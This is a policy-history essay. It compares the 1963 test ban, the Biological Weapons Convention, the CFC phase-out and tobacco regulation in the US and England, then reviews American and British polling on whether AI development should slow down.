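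According to some accounts, letters to Washington at first ran heavily against the treaty, and Cousins and the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban reversed this. The claim about the mail is harder to establish than the poll figures. If it is true, the letters were a poor guide to public opinion, since most people favoured a ban before there was a treaty. People who write to Congress often feel more strongly than those who don't.

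The campaign doesn't seem to have added many votes either. Ratification needed 67 senators, and on 29 July officials were already predicting between 80 and 83 votes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The Miller Center's *Meetings* describes a recording of Kennedy's 7 August meeting with the committee, whose members were still reviewing an advertising campaign that had yet to run. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 on 24 September. Time's *Foreign Relations* judged that the outcome had never been in serious doubt.

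The committee may still have kept support for the treaty from falling during two months of controversy. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, attacked the treaty in public, and Cousins debated him on television. Six of the seven members of a Senate subcommittee signed a report warning of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages", according to Time's *Some Thoughts on Destiny*. Campaigners had probably done their most important work in earlier years, by making presidents answer for nuclear testing.

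The Joint Chiefs mattered more to the vote, because their open opposition could have defeated the treaty. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. On 12 August they supported ratification, with reservations. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy had won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty passed in part because he had agreed to continue much of what the original campaigners wanted to end.

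### Testing after the treaty

NTI's *Global Nuclear Testing 1945-2006* counts 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests in all, including explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. They fall into these periods:

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–53 | 43 | 8 |
| 1954–58 | 151 | 75 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 138 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964–68 | 229 | 75 |
| 1969–92 | 454 | 419 |

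About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after 1963. Boyer points out that the United States tested more in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. That comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the earlier years include the moratorium. But the United States also conducted one and a half times as many tests in 1964–68 as in 1954–58, when the moratorium covered only the last weeks. The Soviet total was the same in both periods, and the rate was far below that of 1961–62. The higher cost of underground tests may have slowed the Soviet programme, though it had also just completed an unusually large series.

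The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign the treaty. According to Burr and Montford, France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and made its last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty worked well against fallout, even though it did not bind every country that was testing.

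The test ban did little to slow weapons development. Boyer describes missiles that could carry up to 16 warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and underground tests of bombs fifty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who in 1975 called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

Public concern collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded when only 25 came in the spring of 1964. Boyer gives several reasons. The treaty looked like progress, and the risk of war may in fact have fallen as relations improved. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television to show. Officials promoted peaceful nuclear power, and nuclear strategy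 became a subject for specialists. Vietnam and other causes competed for activists' energy. Large-scale antinuclear activism returned only with the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty relieved the pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the problem. Governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later, and it has still not come into force.

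Wittner views the same history more favourably. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, he calls the treaty a turning point that eased the Cold War, showed that arms control was feasible and opened the way to later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The test ban did little to cause this directly, since it still allowed underground tests, which are enough to develop a bomb. It probably helped by making the later treaties easier to negotiate, but this is hard to prove because the Cuban missile crisis might have led to them anyway.

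### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

The history of biological weapons gives less reason to believe that rivals keep their word. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced, without waiting for a Soviet promise, that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value, since germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that poorer states might adopt a cheap means of mass killing if the United States showed that it worked. American forces had destroyed their stocks by 1973.

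The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat carried out weapons research behind a civilian pharmaceutical front, and the whole programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme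 was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the breach in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, a convention without inspections gave the Americans no way to discover the Soviet programme and Soviet officials no way to confirm that the American one had ended.

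The United States nevertheless kept to Nixon's decision after Sverdlovsk and did not rebuild its stocks, because it had never made its restraint depend on Soviet behaviour. A country can stop alone when it thinks a weapon adds little to its security. The danger is that its rival may value the weapon more, as the Soviet military evidently did.

### Fear, verification and partial bans

The two cases differ most in how quickly cheating would be discovered. Suppose each side in the earlier prisoner's dilemma gets 3 a year if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. A cheat whose rival finds out and responds after a year gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, while a cheat who is never discovered gains 1 every year. American instruments would have detected a Soviet atmospheric test in 1964 within days, and Americans had already shown in 1961 that they would support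 a response. Biopreparat operated for well over a decade before the West understood its scale.

A treaty between enemies can therefore last without trust if each side can check on the other without asking permission. Negotiators in 1963 got such a treaty by banning only the tests they could detect, which left out a large part of what worried them. Better instruments have since reduced this tradeoff between verification and coverage. Burr and Montford noted in 2003 that monitors could detect underground explosions above one kiloton with high probability.

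Fear helped bring governments into negotiations in 1958 and again after the missile crisis, but it did not reliably build support for ending tests. In 1961 fear of the Soviet Union made Americans want more tests, and after 1963 their concern faded once the clouds and the contaminated milk had gone. Campaigners who win support by pointing to a visible harm may lose it when governments remove the harm but leave its cause in place.

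The record of 1959 to 1963 gives little support to critics who suppose that holding out against the partial ban would have produced a complete one. The Soviet Union refused a limited ban throughout those years, no complete ban resulted, and the two powers exploded 244 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. Without the partial ban, there would probably have been more testing in the atmosphere. A stronger criticism is that many of the treaty's supporters treated it as a victory and stopped campaigning, while the weapons laboratories had a promise of funds and a programme of tests to carry out.

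## Could a profitable industry be overruled? Ozone-depleting chemicals and tobacco

The test ban did little harm to the weapons laboratories, but the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals and cigarettes faced demands to sell much less of a profitable product, or none at all. The chemical companies accepted a complete stop 16 years after scientists first warned about their product. American cigarette companies, which are still in business, held off regulation of the cigarette itself for 45 years after the government's first major warning.

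### The spray-can scare

Researchers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, so companies used them to cool refrigerators, push hairspray out of cans, clean electronic parts and make insulating foam. By the mid-1970s, the chemical company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

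In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about what happens to these gases. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

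Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can react with another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

DuPont and other producers paid for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed that CFCs posed a significant threat to health or the environment. Its spokesmen also warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

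Consumer companies moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned almost all of them nationwide. Butane, the fuel in cigarette lighters, was a cheap replacement.

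DuPont therefore lost this fight within four years, despite a well-financed publicity campaign. European governments refused to copy the American ban, so their chemical companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the ban cost American manufacturers 20% of the global market. It also left them with excess capacity, which kept real prices from rising for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that strict rules at home hurt its business when its foreign rivals faced none.

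### The stall and the ozone hole

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The group had little to do, because public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone, much as worry about fallout faded after 1963. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its forecast to a loss of 2–4%, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on replacements.

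In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. Researchers had expected a slow decline, and none of their models had predicted such a rapid loss. They disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

Politicians and campaigners acted before the answer was known. In spring 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFC production, and Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole drew public attention that a declining trend never could. They call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

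That June, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, two scientists at DuPont, began to review the evidence. By then, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Steed and McFarland concluded that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on production.

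Twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, twenty-eight months after the Antarctic paper. Industrial countries promised to halve their production by the end of the century. Developing countries could still increase theirs for a time, so the expected cut worldwide was about 35%, as Time reported two years later. The Option Space, a policy newsletter, stresses the treaty's trade sanctions and its "start-and-strengthen" design, which let members tighten the limits without negotiating a new agreement.

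### Two accounts of the treaty

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, and Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, wrote the best-known histories of the agreement. They describe much the same events but explain them differently.

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Benedick presents the treaty as a diplomatic achievement in which governments accepted real costs to prevent a harm that nobody had yet proved. He gives much of the credit to American leadership and to Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme. He also says that the negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic hole aside because no one could explain it, and relied instead on models of global ozone. This is consistent with Maxwell and Briscoe, since the hole could still have made ministers and companies more willing to negotiate.

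Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to expert assessment. In his account, an international scientific review completed in the mid-1980s made it hard to keep claiming that too little was known to act. After 1987, panels of engineers, many from companies that used CFCs, found that users could give them up faster than governments had assumed, so governments tightened the treaty.

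DuPont's conduct in 1986 fits Parson's account well, because Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in the international review. Benedick's account better explains why European governments, whose industry still wanted room to grow, signed a treaty that required cuts. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on when the important change happened. In Benedick's account it came in the negotiations of 1986 and 1987, while in Parson's it ran from the scientific review to the tightening of the treaty several years later.

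### DuPont changes sides

The protocol did not persuade DuPont to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by a campaign group. Later that month an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. By then, aircraft measurements had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. McFarland, the panel's only industry member, and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

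Smith (1998) describes 1986 to 1988 as a single phase in which DuPont lobbied first for a binding treaty and then for a stronger one. Heckert's letter shows that DuPont began lobbying for a stronger treaty only near the end of that period. Once it changed sides, though, it pushed hard. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 1991 DuPont urged the American government to go faster, and President Bush moved the country's deadline up to the end of 1995.

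Heckert said DuPont had simply followed the science, and another executive told Congress that nobody that week had discussed the financial effects. The timing in March 1988 supports their account. But DuPont had already accepted limits in 1986, when the science was much less certain, and Maxwell and Briscoe point to commercial reasons for doing so.

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the main types had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company could give them up without threatening its survival, unlike a small producer that made little else.

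Regulation could also create a better business. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1 a kilogram, for $100,000. If the law forces everyone to switch, half the customers might find another method while the rest pay $5 a kilogram for the substitute, so the company would sell 50 tonnes for $250,000. It could not make this change alone, because customers would buy CFCs from a rival for $1. Users had little reason to fight the higher price, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If the chemical in a $500 refrigerator cost the manufacturer $10 instead of $2, the buyer would hardly notice.

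Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group also believed that strict American rules were coming anyway. A treaty would bind European producers as well, and its timetable was slower than the Environmental Protection Agency wanted. After its experience with aerosols, DuPont had good reason to prefer weaker rules for everyone to stricter rules for Americans alone.

The CFC industry changed its mind under pressure more than it was overruled by governments. Without the threat of American regulation, DuPont would probably have kept selling CFCs, as it did when that threat receded in the early 1980s.

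DuPont did not get everything it wanted afterwards. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, even though DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of demand with them. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning.

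### How ready were the substitutes?

People often explain the Montreal Protocol by saying that DuPont already had a replacement to sell. The Option Space claims that the company had developed profitable alternatives before the treaty, and that this turned it from an opponent into a supporter. European chemical producers suspected the same thing at the time.

Evidence from the period suggests that DuPont did not have adequate substitutes ready when it announced its phase-out of CFCs in 1988. Its chemists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the company announced the phase-out, officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont also warned that people might have to redesign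 airtight buildings to let in breezes until new air-conditioning equipment was available, the newspaper reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

Progress was then fairly quick. DuPont said that in 1990 it would begin commercial production of a substitute for the CFC used in car air conditioners and home refrigerators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*.

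In 1986, DuPont had no substitutes ready to sell, but it knew which chemicals to work on and believed it could bring them to market in about five years if governments guaranteed customers. Companies did much of the remaining work because they expected the law to require it, so substitutes became available partly because of the reversal. Chemists still needed promising candidates to start from, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to end refrigeration if there had been none.

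The treaty has lasted and has worked. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits it with halting 99% of global production of these chemicals.

### Cigarettes in Congress

Cigarettes had a much larger place in American life than CFCs did. A 1954 Gallup survey found that 47% of adults smoked, according to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, which notes that Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson did too. The federal government placed no serious restrictions on cigarette advertising or on smoking in public.

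In January 1964 an expert committee advising the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, then planned to require strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. Tobacco companies took the matter to Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states had great influence. Congress passed its first law on smoking in 1965, within eighteen months of the report, and it protected the industry from stricter rules. The law required packets to state only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and it barred the commission and the states for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements.

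The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, caused the companies more trouble. Its rules required broadcasters to air all sides of a controversial issue even if one side could not pay, and in 1967 it applied this requirement to cigarette advertising. According to the National Cancer Institute (2020), broadcasters typically ran about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements, and between 1967 and 1971 they gave away nearly $200 million of airtime. Cigarette consumption dropped immediately.

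Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. The ban restricted the companies, but it also helped them, because broadcasters no longer had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages.

Over the next two decades, most new restrictions came from states and cities. Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, reports that by 1995 health officials had counted 1,238 state laws on tobacco control. Forty-one states restricted smoking in government workplaces and 32 in restaurants. Cigarette consumption and adult smoking rates fell by roughly half between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s. The industry lost much of its market without a dramatic defeat.

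### From Congress to the courts

Smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost. The companies argued that smokers had known the risk and accepted it, and the warnings printed on packets supported this argument. In May 1994 Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued on behalf of the state for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses through Medicaid, the public health programme. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not easily argue that it had accepted the risk.

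Moore and his private lawyers filed in a court where a judge decided cases alone, because a poll they had commissioned in four counties suggested that a jury would side with the companies. The result was the same when they repeated the poll without respondents who disliked all lawsuits. In 1997 the judge ruled that the companies could not argue that the state had gained from tobacco taxes or from smokers dying early. Mississippi's governor had meanwhile sued Moore to stop the case, and lost.

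In July 1997 the tobacco companies settled with Mississippi for $3.6 billion, and in August with Florida for $11.3 billion. Florida had changed its law so that the companies could no longer argue that smokers had accepted the risk. Its legislature had added the change to an obscure bill in the last week of the session and passed it without debate.

By then 31 other states had sued. Derthick argues that states rushed to sue because the companies paid for their settlements by raising cigarette prices nationwide. If smokers in a state buy 100 million packets a year and the price rises by 20 cents to pay for settlements elsewhere, they pay an extra $20 million, and the state gets none of it unless it has its own settlement. Even attorneys general who disliked the lawsuits therefore had a reason to join. This is the positive feedback Baumgartner and Jones describe.

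In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general had asked Congress to enact a wider deal that would have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes as an addictive drug. Senator John McCain toughened the bill to satisfy anti-smoking campaigners, the industry spent heavily on advertisements against it, and by the summer of 1998 it had failed. The lawyers then resumed private negotiations. In November the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and gave up billboard advertising. Including the four earlier deals, the promised payments came to about $246 billion over 25 years. Viscusi and Hersch call it the industry's first major payout from litigation after decades of successful defence.

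Spill, Licari and Ray (2001), in *Taking on tobacco*, conclude that the attorneys general made a new national policy through the courts, partly out of partisan self-interest. Derthick doubts that they were carrying out the public's wishes. In five polls from 1997, between 64% and 76% of respondents said that smokers were mainly to blame for their illnesses. When the bill was failing in Congress in 1998, only 28% wanted to force a settlement on the companies.

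The companies also lost less than the total payments, because smokers covered most of the cost through higher prices. The agreement protected the manufacturers from new competitors that had not signed it. Snyder (2007) reports the economist Jeremy Bulow's view that the agreement was far from good public policy, and an estimate that it reduced smoking by 4%. According to Derthick, states spent only about 9% of the money on preventing smoking in 2000–01. In one year, Illinois put 72% of its share into property-tax relief. Because states now shared in the revenue from cigarettes, they had a financial interest in continued sales.

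### The 2009 law

The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress granted it in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. The new law let the FDA regulate how companies make and market cigarettes, and it banned flavours other than menthol. It also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright or reducing their nicotine to zero.

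Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported the bill. Its smaller competitors opposed it, complaining that limits on advertising would protect the company that already sold the most. Like DuPont, Philip Morris expected to do better than its rivals under rules that bound everyone. Its support made the bill easier to pass and also helps explain why the law stopped well short of ending the business.

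### Did American tobacco policy change suddenly?

Political scientists disagree about whether tobacco fits punctuated equilibrium theory. Baumgartner and Jones treat the settlement as a clear case of dramatic change. Michael Givel's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Limbo* (2006) tested the theory on state tobacco policy from 1990 to 2003. Health groups had organised, the policy image of tobacco had worsened and the courts had opened as a new venue, all conditions the theory associates with a burst of change. But Givel found no sharp break in the policies states adopted. In his view, the tobacco lobby mobilised in response and kept most of its influence over state legislatures.

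The two sides are partly measuring different things. Baumgartner and Jones look at a national agreement that attorneys general negotiated, while Givel counts what state governments enacted. An industry can lose badly in one venue and hold its position in another. Derthick's history supports Givel on legislation, since it describes laws tightening gradually over decades.

Sloan and Trogdon, in *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, partly answer Givel. They compared state cigarette taxes before and after the settlement, using beer taxes to account for changes unrelated to tobacco. Cigarette taxes were about 10 cents a packet higher afterwards, which they take as evidence that the litigation had weakened the industry politically. State taxes in 2000 ranged from 2.5 cents in Virginia to $1.11 in New York, so the increase was much smaller than the existing differences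 between states.

Givel's end date may matter more. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that no state had a full ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars at the end of 2000. Ten years later, 25 states did, and most of the change came after 2003. This looks more like a burst than anything in Givel's period, though it came nearly forty years after the Surgeon General's report. The settlement may have contributed, but so did evidence about second-hand smoke and the example of the first states to act.

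### The British vote of 2006

The British government moved much faster on indoor smoking, after a long period of inaction. In 1998 its own scientific advisers concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes lung cancer, but ministers still preferred voluntary agreements with employers and the hospitality trade. When the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) began campaigning for a law, the idea seemed "an impossible dream", its former chief executive Deborah Arnott recalls in ASH's *Celebrating 20 Years Since Parliament Voted to Introduce Indoor Smokefree Legislation* (2026).

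Labour won the May 2005 general election promising a partial smoking ban that would exempt private members' clubs and pubs that did not serve food. The government claimed that 10% to 30% of pubs would be exempt. *The impact of partial smokefree legislation on health inequalities*, which surveyed 1,150 pubs in north-west England, raised the concern that pubs in poorer areas were less likely to serve food, so the plan might leave smoke in the places where people already suffered most from it.

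Parliament's Health Select Committee visited Ireland, which had banned smoking in pubs in March 2004, and found that the ban worked even in Dublin's busiest bars. It judged the British exemptions unfair and unworkable. Liverpool's council pushed for its own local law, according to the Local Government Association, and Scotland had already decided on a full ban. Labour members of Parliament rebelled against the compromise until the government granted a free vote, in which party leaders do not tell members how to vote.

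On 14 February 2006 the House of Commons voted by 452 to 125 to include all pubs in the smoking ban, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2006). It then refused, by 384 to 184, to exempt private clubs. Tony Blair, the prime minister, voted for the full ban, which went further than his manifesto. *MPs outlaw smoking in all pubs and clubs* (Brown and Russell, 2006) reported that Patricia Hewitt, the health secretary, had hinted a few hours before the vote that she would support an exemption for clubs. Her opponents mocked her for voting against her own bill.

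As in Mississippi, the change of venue mattered. While ministers controlled the decision, they could agree on a compromise and instruct their members to support it. The free vote gave the decision to individual members, most of whom had no reason to defend the compromise.

The businesses affected were also divided. Pub owners feared that private clubs would win their customers if only pubs had to ban smoking, and the British Beer and Pub Association welcomed the vote because it gave everyone "a level playing field". Tobacco companies had therefore lost an ally in the pub trade. About half of workers already had workplaces that had gone smoke-free voluntarily, so the law mainly affected the hospitality trade.

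The smoking ban took effect in England on 1 July 2007. *Effect of Smoke-Free Legislation on Adult Smoking Behaviour in England* reports compliance of 98–99% and public support of 79% in 2009. ASH's *Smokefree 18 years on* reports that support had reached 82% by 2014 and had grown most during the debate from 2004 onwards. Politicians of every party now claim credit for the law.

Free votes have since become customary for British laws on smoking. In 2026 Parliament went further and permanently banned tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, starting in January 2027. Arnott, in *How the generational smoking ban came to pass*, traces the idea to a 2012 meeting of experts, where she dismissed it. Rishi Sunak adopted it as prime minister in 2023, after someone suggested it as a long shot for his party conference speech.

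### How long each reversal took

The table counts years from the first authoritative or widely discussed warning, and a different starting point would change the numbers. Molina and Rowland had only a hypothesis in 1974. If the count started from the 1988 findings on northern ozone, governments would have taken two years to agree to a full phase-out.

| | CFCs | Cigarettes in the United States | Indoor smoking in England |
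|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Government advisers' report, 1998 |
| First national law | Aerosol ban, 1978 (4 years) | Labelling law, 1965 (1 year) | Full indoor ban, 2006 (8 years) |
| Decisive measure | London phase-out, 1990 (16 years) | Settlement, 1998 (34 years); FDA law, 2009 (45 years) | Full indoor ban, 2006 (8 years) |
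| Trigger | Antarctic ozone hole, then proof of wider losses | Mississippi's lawsuit, 1994 | Labour rebellion over a partial ban |
| Change of venue | National regulators to a treaty conference | Congress to state courts, then back to Congress | Cabinet to a free vote |
| Substitute | Known in the laboratory, about five years from market | No equally popular one | Smokers could go outside |
| Industry's position | DuPont accepted limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | United resistance until the late 1990s; Philip Morris backed the 2009 law | Tobacco companies opposed; pubs wanted one rule for all |

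The English vote was the most sudden reversal. Parliament rejected a manifesto promise within ten months of the election and replaced it with a stricter rule. The reversal on CFCs took about five years, from the Antarctic paper in May 1985 to the London agreement in June 1990, and followed a decade in which governments had restricted spray cans and then lost interest. DuPont's final step, however, came less than three weeks after Heckert's letter.

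American tobacco policy changed abruptly only once, in the four and a half years between Moore's lawsuit and the national settlement. Change was slow before and after, and smoking had already fallen by about half before Moore filed his case. The companies kept their product, their largest brands and most of their customers' loyalty. Only the CFC producers were overruled in the sense of having to stop, and the largest of them had asked for the rule by the time it came.

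## Is public support for slowing AI strong enough to move governments?

The tobacco companies paid for a settlement that few Americans had wanted to force on them. AI companies are in almost the opposite position, because most Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, and the federal government has not forced a slowdown. Whether that can last depends less on how large the majority is than on how much its members care and what remedy would satisfy them.

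### How many Americans want AI to slow down

In 2023 the polling company YouGov questioned 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

The majority was no larger three years later. In May 2026, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September poll by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's joint polling centre, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Another pollster found that month that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, as Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants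 a say in AI development*.

Sampling error in a national poll is usually three or four points, which is too small to explain a gap between 50% and 71%, but differences in method and wording probably can. When Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, 6 in 10 registered voters said it was moving too quickly. A parent who dislikes AI in schools might agree but have no opinion about frontier models. People can also think the pace is too fast without wanting governments to act.

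Opinion of AI in general has become more negative, though not steadily. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, but Semafor notes that attitudes had improved in the two years before that. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, found that 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). In NBC's exit polls for the November elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it (NDTV Profit, 2026).

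### How the question changes the answer

Politicians who oppose limits on AI usually mention China, so it matters whether voters change their minds when a poll question mentions it too. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development of AI, to manage its risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but the wording made that an easy choice, since "careful" sounds sensible and doesn't specify a speed.

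In a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted to slow development down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The country could do both if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to give some of it up. Otherwise, people would have to choose, and the poll doesn't show which they would prefer. Similarly, in 1963 most Americans wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and even more approved of testing once the Soviet Union had resumed.

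AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of each goal separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans gave China and economic growth more weight than Democrats did. These ratings suggest that voters find rivalry with China less persuasive than officials do, though people can easily call several goals important when they don't have to give anything up for them.

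CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most expect it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. But Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. A year later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many people seem to want to keep the AI they have but not get the AI that companies are trying to build. A halt to training new frontier models would do roughly that, but opponents would describe it as stopping AI and supporters as stopping superintelligence. Both descriptions would be partly true, and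 poll results would probably be very different depending on which one the question used.

People worry more consistently about jobs. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 65% said AI would decrease the number of jobs in the country, 18% said it would increase it and 17% expected no effect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 expected fewer jobs, and Bentley and Gallup, who asked about the next decade, found that nearly 8 in 10 did. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which voters said by 56% to 21% that AI hurts job creation, by 63% to 13% that it hurts privacy, and by 42% to 27% that it hurts the national economy. In the September CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Even so, more workers thought AI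 would make their own job easier than thought it would make it harder.

Voters agree much less about who should act. In the December 2025 Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. A party could therefore win over many voters by taking up the issue, but no party's voters expect it to do so yet.

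### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about its growing use. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. British opinion on superintelligence may be close to American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI models smarter than humans.

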